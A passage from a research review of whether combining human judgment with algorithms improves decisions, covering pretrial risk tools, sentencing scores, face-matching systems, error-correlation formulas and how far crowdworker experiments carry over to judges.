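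Whether the judge alone or the PSA alone is better therefore depends on how bad each error is. The judge alone was clearly preferable if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. According to the paper's abstract, replacing the judge with the PSA yields worse performance, but the evidence across all new crimes is inconclusive when the two errors are weighted equally. The evidence was clearer for non-white arrested people, for whom the PSA alone made significantly more errors in total.

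A longer version of the analysis from 2024, also by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives the ratio for two other outcomes: 1.63 for missing court and 0.35 for violent crime. Only about 5% of people were rearrested for a violent crime, so cash bail set to prevent one was unnecessary for nearly everyone who received it. The PSA alone was not clearly preferable for any of the three outcomes at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

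The researchers also looked for a rule for when the judge should use the PSA. The best rule was to show it to the judge only in extreme cases, when all three risks were high. This would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model that is now well behind the leading systems. Its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. A newer model might use the facts better, but it would have the same few facts.

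### No change in crime

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which covers what happened to people after the hearing. Among those with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Most of the others received bail of $500 or less. Yet 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The PSA also had no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

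Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court were only slightly more likely to miss it than people with low scores. The other is that bail had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that about 95% of arrested people would have behaved the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

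If the second explanation is right, even a perfect forecast would have prevented little crime. The lack of any change in crime is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of the PSA or the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues' comparison is more informative about accuracy because it concerns who would have been rearrested on a signature bond, not whether cash bail would have stopped them.

### Why the score looks better in one city than the other

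Angelova and colleagues found that an algorithm would have done better than most judges, while the Dane County trial found that the PSA would have been harsher than the judge and no more accurate. These findings conflict partly because of how the researchers made the comparison.

Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release as many people as each judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not adjust the PSA's recommendations in this way, and the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. A tool that flags more people than a judge does will usually flag more harmless ones, even if it ranks people by risk just as well as the judge. Some of the PSA's false positives may therefore result from Dane County's threshold for cash bail. Lowering the PSA's share to 25% would show how much of the difference in false positives remained.

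The tools may also differ in quality. The PSA was only weakly associated with missed court dates in Dane County, which suggests that changing the threshold would not have made it a strong predictor there. The judges may differ too, and a result from one Wisconsin county could reflect a few unusually able commissioners. In Angelova and colleagues' city, a study of only the best judges would have reached the opposite conclusion from a study of all of them.

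### Young defendants in Virginia

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city are allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is reasonable to treat their overrides as predictions. Sentencing judges have other aims, including matching punishment to the offender's blame.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing felony defendants. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But public safety did not detectably improve, and incarceration did not fall even though the state had told judges that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

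The judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other objectives. In particular, they were lenient with young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. But age is a strong predictor of reoffending, so a judge who refuses to punish people for being young loses much of the score's predictive value.

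Stevenson and Doleac also simulated judges following the recommendations completely, and found that incarceration of people under 23 would have risen relative to that of older defendants. Whether the judges' overrides made sentencing better or worse depends on whether that relative increase would have been acceptable, which measures of predictive accuracy cannot determine.

### Rich and poor defendants

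Other departures from a score are harder to defend. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges to sentence a fictional defendant. They varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent, and whether the judge received a risk assessment.

The risk assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. This may be because judges thinking about blame see poverty as a hardship that calls for leniency, while judges thinking about risk see it as a sign that the defendant will reoffend.

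The cases were invented, so the sentences could not be checked against defendants' later behaviour, and the experiment cannot show whether the risk assessment made judges more accurate. Judges may also decide differently with a real defendant in front of them. But the participants were real judges and the researchers assigned the information at random, so this is good evidence that the same kind of advice can shift professionals' decisions in opposite directions depending on who the defendant is. Stevenson and Doleac also found racial disparities in how Virginia's judges applied the scores, according to the abstract of a 2021 Harvard lecture by Stevenson.

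### Probation officers

Probation officers also receive risk scores, which help determine how closely they supervise each person, and they can usually override the assigned risk level. Their overrides are easier to check than a judge's because people on probation live in the community whatever their risk level. The check is still imperfect, because close supervision may prevent some crimes and so make an officer's decision to raise someone's risk level look mistaken. It may also uncover crimes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which makes the decision look right.

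Suppose a tool rates 100 people convicted of sex offences as low risk, and their officers move them all to high risk. If only 10 of them are rearrested, compared with 40 of every 100 other people rated high risk, the officers' ratings predict rearrest less well than the tool's original ones. But an officer may supervise someone closely because a new offence would be especially serious, even if it is unlikely, and a tool that predicts any rearrest counts a shoplifting charge the same as a sexual assault.

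## Why does combining help in some settings and hurt in others?

Averaging examiners' ratings with an accurate network's scores improved face identification, but people who saw an algorithm's answer before deciding usually did worse than the algorithm alone. Much of the difference depends on whether the person and the algorithm make the same errors, and on whether a formula combines their judgments or the person has to choose between them.

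### When errors cancel

Suppose that a person and an algorithm each estimate the same quantity, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The person's errors have a standard deviation of h and the algorithm's have one of m, so their average squared errors are h² and m². If someone averages the two estimates, the error is half the sum of the two separate errors. Squaring that and averaging over many cases gives:

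error variance of the average = (h² + m² + 2rhm) / 4

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

Suppose an algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of m = 1 and a less accurate person's have a standard deviation of h = 1.5. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average of their estimates has an error variance of (2.25 + 1) / 4 = 0.81, below the algorithm's 1. If the correlation r is 0.5, the variance is (2.25 + 1 + 1.5) / 4 = 1.19, so the average is worse than the algorithm alone. Averaging helps only when the correlation is below 0.25.

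If the person's estimate is 1.5 too high and the algorithm's is 1 too low, their average is 0.25 too high. If both are too high by those amounts, the average is 1.25 too high, which is worse than the algorithm alone. The more correlated their errors are, the more often both err in the same direction.

Giving the more reliable judge more weight reduces the damage. The best weight for the person is:

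w = (m² − rhm) / (h² + m² − 2rhm)

The table compares plain averaging with this weighting, for an algorithm whose own error variance is 1:

| Person's h | Correlation r | Plain average | Best weighted average | Person's best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.96 | 14% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 10% |

If the errors are unrelated, plain averaging helps only when h is below 1.73, while the best weighting helps with any unbiased person, however inaccurate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit on h is 1.30 for plain averaging and 2 for the best weighting.

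The AUC results for faces do not follow from this calculation, because it concerns squared error and a pair of photographs has no "true" score to measure error against. But the formula offers a possible explanation for the proximal accuracy rule. It also suggests why the largest accuracy gap at which combining still helps could differ between two face tests, since the overlap in errors may have differed too.

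### How much do people and machines err together?

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimated these correlations for a different visual task. People and neural networks identified objects such as birds, boats and ovens in 4,800 images, some blurred with heavy visual noise. People also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. On some images, at most one of six people was right but at least four of five networks were. On others, all six people were right and confident but at most one network was.

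A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Adding a person to a network therefore provided more new information than adding a second network of similar accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity more strictly than most researchers. The person and the network must beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, not just each partner alone. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, exactly when this happens. If p and q measure how clearly the person and the network separate right labels from wrong ones, relative to their noise, the strength of the combination is:

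strength² = (p² + q² − 2rpq) / (1 − r²)

The formula implies that the person's strength must be between about 72% and 127% of the network's, given the correlations used for the predictions (0.33 between person and network, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between networks). If the correlation between person and network were 0.6, the range would shrink to between about 93% and 101%, except in a special case where the person is so weak that the model can use their answers to subtract errors that the person and the network share. In the experiment, pairing a person with AlexNet, one of the less accurate networks, did not always beat pairing two people.

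These correlations cannot be applied to faces, where a look-alike may fool both a person and a network. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) compared people's and algorithms' judgments of how alike faces are. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, the study's 4,000 participants generally agreed with the commercial and open-source software about similarity. The viewer's recognition skill, the viewer's race and the race of the face all heavily influenced accuracy.

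A person's agreement with an algorithm rises with the person's accuracy, even when their errors are unrelated. If errors are unrelated, a network that is right on 90% of pairs would agree with a person who is right on 70% of them about 66% of the time, and with a person who is right on 95% about 86% of the time. So even if skilled recognisers agree with algorithms more than other people do, they may not share the algorithms' mistakes and could still be good partners. To find out whether they share a network's mistakes, researchers would have to look at the pairs the network gets wrong.

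Even if more accurate people share more errors with the algorithm, their accuracy could make up for it. In the averaging formula, a person with h = 1.5 whose errors are unrelated to the algorithm's brings the variance down to 0.81, while a much more accurate person, with h = 1.1 but a correlation of 0.5, brings it down to 0.83. An agency choosing people to work with its software would need to measure both their accuracy and how much their errors overlap with the software's.

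Some error in predicting reoffending is unavoidable, even when human and machine predictions are averaged. Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of rearrest, a human predicts 20% and a tool predicts 40%. Their errors cancel, so the average is exactly right. But the expected Brier score, for which lower is better, only improves from 0.22 to 0.21. Even a successful combination may therefore gain too little for a small experiment to detect.

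### Choosing is harder than averaging

A person who has seen the algorithm's answer often chooses between the two judgments instead of averaging them. If the person with h = 1.5 tosses a coin to decide which estimate to use, the expected squared error is (2.25 + 1) / 2 = 1.63, twice the 0.81 that averaging achieves with unrelated errors. Both methods weight the judgments equally overall, but only averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Choosing beats the algorithm only if the person has some idea of which judgment is better in each case.

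Donahue and colleagues work out how good that idea has to be. They divide cases into kinds, such as sharp and blurred photographs, and assume that for each kind the combined error lies between the person's error and the algorithm's. They then prove that complementarity is impossible in any of these situations:

- The person's and the algorithm's error rates are the same for every kind of case.
- One of them is at least as accurate as the other on every kind of case.
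- The person's judgment gets the same weight on every kind of case.

The last result seems to contradict the success of averaging examiners' judgments with a network's, which gave the examiner half the weight every time. The model behind the last result assumes that combining cannot push the error below both partners' errors within a single kind of case. Averaging can do this, as in the drop from 2.25 and 1 to 0.81. The model's results therefore apply better to people choosing whom to believe than to fusion.

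When the algorithm is more accurate on average, their condition for complementarity is:

(H − A) × average weight on the person < covariance of that weight with (a − h)

H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, while h and a are their errors on a particular kind of case. The left side is the error added by giving weight to the less accurate of the two. The right side is large when the person gets more weight on the cases where the algorithm does relatively badly.

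Their hypothetical doctors, introduced at the start of this report, show how this works. Half of the patients are of each type, and the doctors' own judgment gets a weight of 25% for type 1 and 75% for type 2:

| Average error | Type 1 | Type 2 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller differences:** doctors | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Algorithm | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Together | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
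| **Larger differences:** doctors | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Algorithm | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Together | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

In both versions, the loss on the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The covariance is 0.10 in the first version, which is too small, and 0.175 in the second, which is large enough. The doctors use the algorithm in the same way both times, but this helps only when they and the algorithm have clearly different strengths. Both can be less accurate on the same cases, as they might be with blurred photographs, provided that accuracy falls much more for one than for the other.

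In this model, complementarity can also make predictions worse for some cases. In the second version, the combination's error for type 2 patients was 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the doctors alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that when a combination beats both partners overall, at least one kind of case gets no benefit compared with the person alone. If the kinds of case are racial groups, a border force could improve its overall accuracy while making more mistakes with one group.

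### New information and double counting

A person can also help by knowing something the algorithm doesn't, as a judge may after seeing the defendant in court. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure the value of new information from the other direction, as what the algorithm adds for a person who already knows something:

added value = value of both sets of information − value of the person's own

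An accurate algorithm may add almost nothing to a person's judgment if it relies on facts the person has already used. A person may also add almost nothing if they see only facts the algorithm already uses, as in most experiments on predicting reoffending.

When information overlaps, people can also count it twice. Suppose a defendant's long criminal record raises the odds of rearrest from even to three to one, or 75%. A judge reads the record and arrives at 75%. The risk tool, using the same record, also gives 75%. If the judge treats this as separate confirmation, she multiplies the odds by three again and gets nine to one, or 90%. If the true chance is 75%, the advice has made her forecast worse, raising her expected Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21.

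Amin and colleagues call this error correlation neglect, and their model's results depend on how much the person's information overlaps with the algorithm's. With little overlap, people benefit from even a weak algorithm. With moderate overlap, a weak algorithm makes their decisions worse, and only a stronger one helps. With high overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the algorithm decide alone. In all three cases, the algorithm alone eventually becomes the best choice if it keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. These results come from a mathematical model, and nobody has measured the overlap for passport officers or judges.

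There is evidence that radiologists make this error. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, which found that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI system's information and failed to account for its overlap with their own. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the system's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, hospitals should give most cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

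A person who sees the algorithm's answer first may also stop judging independently. In the face-matching experiments, wrong labels made people more likely to repeat the system's errors, and when people overrode the system, it was usually right.

### When the algorithm is the stronger partner

In the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations fell an average of 0.23 standard deviations short of the better partner alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger:

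| More accurate alone | Combination compared with that partner | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another likely reason is that people tend to keep their own answers, which does little harm when they are usually right but much more when the AI is.

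The comparison is between experiments, so it does not prove that a person's relative skill causes the gain. Results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular system will perform. But most of the experiments on faces and reoffending in this report paired untrained people with a more accurate algorithm, which is where the meta-analysis found the largest losses. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference overall.

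Campagner and colleagues saw a related pattern in their clinical data, which they call a "dominance trap", where clinicians became less likely to correct an algorithm's errors when it was much more accurate than they were. Some of this is hard to avoid, because a person who rarely sees a system fail has little reason to check it and few chances to learn what its failures look like.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) replied that the experiments had given people little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers.

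In studies with feedback, the combination scored 0.12 above the better partner, and in studies without it, 0.17 below. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with the combination scoring 0.30 above the better partner with feedback and 0.31 below without it. But the 0.30 figure comes from only 24 results and is uncertain, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Berger and colleagues describe their findings as correlational and call for experiments.

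Feedback did not help in either of the two 2019 experiments on risk tools that varied it. Both predate the period the meta-analysis covers. Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps less when it is noisy or delayed, as it is with rearrests. Feedback is more promising for face matching, where every pair has a definite answer, although border officers may seldom learn it.

A newer meta-analysis found the same main result for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract their results, then pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. Excluding outlying experiments narrowed this gap to 0.20, but it remained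 significant.

The new analysis shows that the earlier result was not limited to older technology or to one set of studies. But it excludes simple predictive models, so it is not direct evidence about risk tools, and it does not cover face-matching software. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

### Answering before seeing the advice

If double counting and lost independence are the problem, an obvious remedy is to have people answer before they see the algorithm's judgment. The best evidence for this remedy is Green and Chen's pretrial experiment, in which the group that answered first did better than the other groups but still worse than the algorithm.

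People can answer first and still use the advice poorly. Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment also answered first, then ignored most of the program's corrections. None of the face-matching experiments described earlier compared the two orders directly, so whether answering first helps officers is unknown.

The more reliable advantage of having the person answer first is that their answer is recorded and independent of the algorithm's. An agency can compare the two answers, measure how much their errors overlap, and combine them with a formula instead of asking the person to revise theirs. The drawback is that someone has to judge every case unaided, which may be practical for a forensic examiner but not at a busy passport gate.

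### Combining judgments with learned weights

Fusion has the strongest evidence in its favour, though nearly all of it comes from studies of faces and other images. Simple averaging requires the human and the machine to be similarly accurate. Learned weights can make use of a less accurate contributor, but agencies need past cases with known answers to estimate the weights. For faces, they can easily create such cases by photographing volunteers. Reoffending outcomes take years to collect and are missing for people who stayed in jail. When Tan and colleagues used learned weights to combine lay votes with COMPAS scores, they found no clear gain.

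An algorithm's probability can be combined with a person's answer even when the person gives only a label and no score. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, by Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, presents ways to do this using the person's past error rates. The Sydney passport officers, for example, accepted 94% of valid photographs and 14% of fraudulent ones. If their errors are unrelated to the algorithm's, a "same" answer multiplies the odds of a match by 0.94 / 0.14, or 6.7, and a "different" answer multiplies them by 0.06 / 0.86, or 0.07. When the algorithm puts the chance of a match at 30%, an officer's "same" would raise it to 74%, and a "different" would lower it to 3%.

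If the officer and the algorithm tend to make the same mistakes, these figures are too extreme, and the formula double counts just as a person would. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule based only on each partner's overall accuracy cannot, in general, guarantee complementarity. The averaging formula shows why, because the same pair, with h = 1.5 and m = 1, gained when r was 0 and lost when r was 0.5. An agency has to test the officer and the algorithm on the same cases to find out whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

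### Sending only some cases to people

The third remedy is to divide the work, so that people decide only the cases where they are likely to do better. This avoids asking them to supervise a system that is nearly always right. It also fits the radiology finding, but few experiments have tested it. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, the person and AI together scored 0.22 standard deviations above the better of the two alone, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 below to 0.87 above, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

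In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, studies that divided the work also had better results than the others. But the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the studies may have differed in other ways.

In facial recognition, the network's mistakes often fall near the decision threshold, so its score helps identify which pairs to send to people. The gains in Knoche and Rigoll's test were still tiny because the volunteers did poorly on the pairs they received. In recidivism prediction, Tan and colleagues found almost nothing in the records that showed whether to trust the lay forecast or COMPAS, so a court would have no good basis for dividing cases between them.

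Routing by score also misses errors on pairs that score far from the threshold. A large database can contain a stranger whose face scores well above the threshold, and a system that sends only borderline pairs to people would accept that match without review.

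## How far do experiments with non-experts carry over to police and courts?

Most of the evidence on how people use an algorithm's advice about faces or reoffending comes from students and paid online workers. Officers and judges have more training and more information, and their mistakes can harm people. In nearly all the experiments, people with advice did no better than the person or the algorithm alone, whichever was better. Professionals might exceed that level if the experimental conditions held participants back. But if the conditions made it unrealistically easy to exceed, the finding is stronger than it looks, because participants still failed to do so.

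### What non-experts lack

Training does not always make people better at comparing faces. On candidate lists, passport officers who did the work every day were no more accurate than students, while specialist examiners were much more accurate. Experiments with students may therefore be a reasonable guide to how well ordinary passport officers compare faces, but a poor guide to how well examiners do. They are a weaker guide to how officers use a system's advice, because people who are equally good at comparing faces may trust it to different degrees.

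Participants in recidivism experiments also lack information. They usually read only a few facts, which the algorithm could use too, so they have no extra information to contribute. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton examined this and other features of such experiments in their 2021 study of rearrest in Pennsylvania. According to *Beyond AI advice*, their online workers saw the true outcome for the first 14 offenders and a risk tool's forecast for the rest.

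Fogliato and colleagues did not expect the workers to beat the tool, because it had every fact the workers had, plus more detail about past offences. The workers saw the tool's forecasts and were right 57.5% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the tool alone and 58% for predicting that nobody would be rearrested. The workers' lack of extra information may explain why they did not beat the tool, but it does not explain why they fell nine points below it. The tool's extra facts do not explain this gap either, because models that used only the facts in the descriptions were 65–66% accurate.

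Judges who meet a defendant may notice things beyond the recorded facts. In a study comparing judges with a pretrial tool in a mid-Atlantic city, this extra information seemed to help only about one in ten judges, and it made the others' decisions worse. An experiment that leaves out such information may therefore fail to show that a few judges use it well while many use it badly.

Face-matching experiments also leave out information that officers can have. Kokje and colleagues used greyscale photographs cropped to the head, with neutral expressions and no clothing or background. A border officer sees the person face to face and can ask questions, but whether this would help her spot a system's errors is conjecture.

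### Professionals and online workers on the same cases

*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) compared professionals with online workers on the same cases and facts, which helps separate the effect of training from that of information. Participants predicted whether people released from prison in Catalonia would return to prison within two years for a new crime. They read 11 cases. The researchers made these by blending the records of similar prisoners, and each case listed 23 facts from RisCanvi, the Catalan justice department's risk tool. Participants gave a forecast, saw the forecast of a statistical model built mainly on the same facts, and could then revise their own.

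These are the AUCs for participants who gave their forecasts as probabilities:

| Group | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, second round | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Online workers, third round | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Justice professionals, first group | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Justice professionals, second group | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Professional data scientists | 0.74 | 0.73 |

After seeing the advice, both groups of justice professionals ranked the cases better than the online workers. This is some evidence that experiments with non-experts understate what professionals can do with a tool. But the groups were small (the 0.70 comes from only six people), and before the advice the second group of professionals did worse than the online workers. The data scientists did best before the advice, so experience of prisons was not the only thing that helped.

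The first group of justice professionals finished slightly above the model, whose AUC on the chosen cases was about 0.75. This is weak evidence of complementarity because only three of the 11 people in these cases returned to prison. Each participant's AUC therefore rests on 24 comparisons (3 × 8), and a lead of 0.02 amounts to about half of one comparison. Portela and colleagues did not test whether the professionals outperformed the model. Other professionals from the same group used a scale that compared each prisoner with the rest, and their AUC rose only from 0.64 to 0.67.

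The size of the professionals' gain is also uncertain, because none of them worked without advice throughout. In the second round, 17 online workers who never saw the model's forecasts scored 0.65, while those who expected a forecast scored 0.58 before seeing it. After seeing it, they improved by 0.08, but ended only 0.01 above the workers who had no advice. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who knew help was coming put less effort into their first answer. The professionals' gain may be inflated in the same way.

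Green and Chen found the opposite in their pretrial experiment. People who expected to see the tool's forecast gave better first answers than people who never saw it. In both cases, first answers were a poor substitute for the answers of a separate group working without help.

### Extra chances to beat the algorithm

Many face-matching experiments show equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. This gives people far more of the system's errors to catch than they would meet at a border. Suppose a system accepts every genuine traveller and 5% of impostors. An officer catches half of the impostors it accepts, but also wrongly stops 1% of genuine travellers. Among 10,000 travellers, the results would be:

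| | 5,000 impostors | 10 impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors the system accepts | 250 | 0.5 |
| Of these, caught by the officer | 125 | 0.25 |
| Genuine travellers the officer stops | 50 | 100 |
| Effect on total errors | 75 fewer | about 100 more |

If both kinds of error count equally, the same officer makes the system's decisions more accurate in the experiment but less accurate at the border. Real officers would probably adjust. When Kokje and colleagues made non-matching pairs rare, participants leaned towards answering "same". In this example, officers who did that would wrongly stop fewer travellers but also catch fewer impostors. The arithmetic is a good reason to expect that balanced sets overstate complementarity, but the experiment does not confirm it, because overall accuracy did not change significantly.

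Some experiments have also understated how accurate algorithms can be. Carragher and Hancock planted errors in their network's answers because participants could have done no better than to agree with the real ones every time. The errors in Kokje and colleagues' experiments were real, but they came from FaceNet, a network from 2015 that got 7% of the pairs wrong.

Carragher and Hancock planted extra errors in the system's answers, which gave participants more chances to improve on it. Even so, no group did better than whichever was more accurate alone, the person or the system, so the extra errors do not weaken that negative result. The errors may even have kept participants more alert than officers would be with a system that almost never fails, though no experiment has tested this on officers.

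It is harder to tell whether giving participants feedback makes the experiments less applicable to courts. Judges seldom get anything like it, and it brought Lin and colleagues' unaided participants closer to a risk tool's performance when rearrest was rare. But feedback did not help in either of the two 2019 experiments that tested it on people who also had a tool's advice. Fogliato and colleagues' workers were no more accurate on their second seven cases with feedback than on their first seven.

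Feedback did help those workers estimate their own accuracy. While they received it, the correlation between their estimates and their real accuracy was 0.49. After it stopped, the correlation was −0.05, and more of them overestimated themselves. An experiment with feedback may therefore overstate how well judges can estimate their own accuracy, but there is little evidence that it overstates complementarity.

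### Pay, blame and time

Online workers usually earn a few dollars, with a bonus for accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues paid $1.50 plus up to $5 for good forecasts. In an earlier pilot, they paid 50 people a flat $10. Most of the findings were virtually identical, although the pilot participants spent less time on each case. The two studies also differed in other ways, including checks that participants were paying attention, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pay. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues varied pay within one experiment and found that rewarding correct answers did not help.

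The bonuses paid in experiments don't reproduce the pressure on a judge, who may be blamed if someone she releases commits a murder. Fear of blame could make her study each case more carefully or follow the tool to protect herself. The closest evidence is that judges deferred more to recommendations just before an election, without much change in defendants' misconduct, but elections are an unusual kind of pressure.

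Online workers also decide quickly. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, they took an average of 15 seconds per assessment, with a median of 10. These figures cover only workers who passed a check on whether they were reading the descriptions, which about 900 of the 1,438 who tried the survey failed. The main results held when the researchers left out the fastest answers, and correct answers took no longer on average than wrong ones.

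But participants chose their own pace, and nobody can learn much more from a paragraph by reading it for ten minutes. The result therefore does not show how an hour with a full case file would affect people's judgments. In face-matching experiments that varied the time limit, people relied more on the system when they had to hurry. Since the systems were usually right, time pressure may have brought people closer to the system's accuracy without helping them exceed it.

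### The form and number of answers

Some experiments ask for a yes-or-no prediction and others for a probability, which Lin and colleagues converted into a yes or no using a 50% cutoff. Fogliato and colleagues asked workers for both. When workers put the chance of rearrest below 50%, they still predicted a rearrest 26% of the time, and only about a third of them always followed the 50% cutoff.

Asking people for yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities hardly affects overall accuracy, but it shifts the errors toward false positives. Workers who had seen the tool's forecasts wrongly predicted rearrest for 49.2% of the people who were not rearrested. That rate falls to 40.8% when the same workers' probabilities are converted into yes-or-no answers. Two researchers could therefore run the same experiment and reach different conclusions about how harsh people are, because they used different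 types of answer.

Probability estimates and yes-or-no answers could give different impressions of how much people use advice. On average, workers who first answered alone and then saw the tool's forecast moved their probability estimate 37% of the way towards it, but they changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers. A court that wants to know whether a tool influences its judges would need to decide which of these measures matters to it. A judge has to release or detain a defendant, so the yes-or-no result may be closer to the decision made in court, though a small change in a judge's estimate could still affect the amount of bail.

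Most experiments are short. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), 20 unaided people each judged 200 defendants from Broward County, four times as many as Dressel and Farid's participants did, but their accuracy was almost the same (62.4% versus 62.1%).

People may keep changing how they use a model's advice as they gain practice. In Portela and colleagues' study, participants' forecasts moved closer to the model's over the 11 cases, including the forecasts they made before seeing the model's. Several said in discussions afterwards that they had gone through the first few cases without much thought. An experiment that stops after 11 or 25 cases may therefore measure people who are still learning how to use the tool. After months of use, they might learn when to overrule it, or they might stop checking it.

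Short sessions also make it easy to mistake luck for skill. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, 31% of workers were more accurate than the tool over 25 cases. A worker needed at least 17 correct answers to beat the tool's average accuracy, and someone with the workers' average accuracy would get that many by chance about one time in five.

### Rearrest as the right answer

Researchers train risk tools to predict rearrest, then score both the tool and the human participants on whether each defendant was rearrested. This may favour the tool. Suppose a participant correctly judges that two men will sell drugs, but only the one in a heavily policed neighbourhood is arrested. The participant's answer about the other man is counted as wrong, while a tool trained on arrests may get both right. But a participant who shares the local police's assumptions may also score well without knowing much about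 who reoffends.

Measuring the size of either effect requires a better measure of crime than arrests. Portela and colleagues used return to prison instead, which has a similar weakness because it also depends on who is caught and how courts treat them.

### Are crowdworkers a substitute for judges?

In *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges*, Lurie and Mulligan (2020) argue that researchers should reconsider using online workers to study how risk tools affect courts. They first object that such experiments reproduce the tool with some care but leave out the judge's education, professional identity and workplace. They conclude that what online workers do is "almost certainly not what judges do in practice".

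The most striking evidence against relying on written cases is a 1975 study of bail by Ebbesen and Konečni. When judges read short written cases, facts such as a prior criminal record influenced their decisions. In court, the same judges almost always followed the district attorney's recommendation. Because the judges were the same, this serious problem lies in the written cases rather than in who reads them. It applies equally to experiments in which real judges sentence fictional defendants, so replacing online workers with judges would not solve it.

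Lurie and Mulligan also cite research in which professionals were less willing than others to take advice, particularly from machines. In Portela and colleagues' study, by contrast, domain experts, most of them justice professionals, revised 37% of their forecasts after seeing the model's, compared with 26% for online workers. Some of the professionals thought they were looking at the RisCanvi algorithm they already used at work, which may explain their willingness. Whether non-experts follow advice more or less readily than professionals probably depends on the profession and the tool.

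The second objection is that the experiments measure only whether a person predicts rearrest more accurately, while a judge also has to consider what punishment the offence deserves. Lurie and Mulligan call this a "framing trap", a term they take from earlier work on fairness in computer science. If judges are lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame, counting every departure from the risk score as an error will misjudge the judges' decisions.

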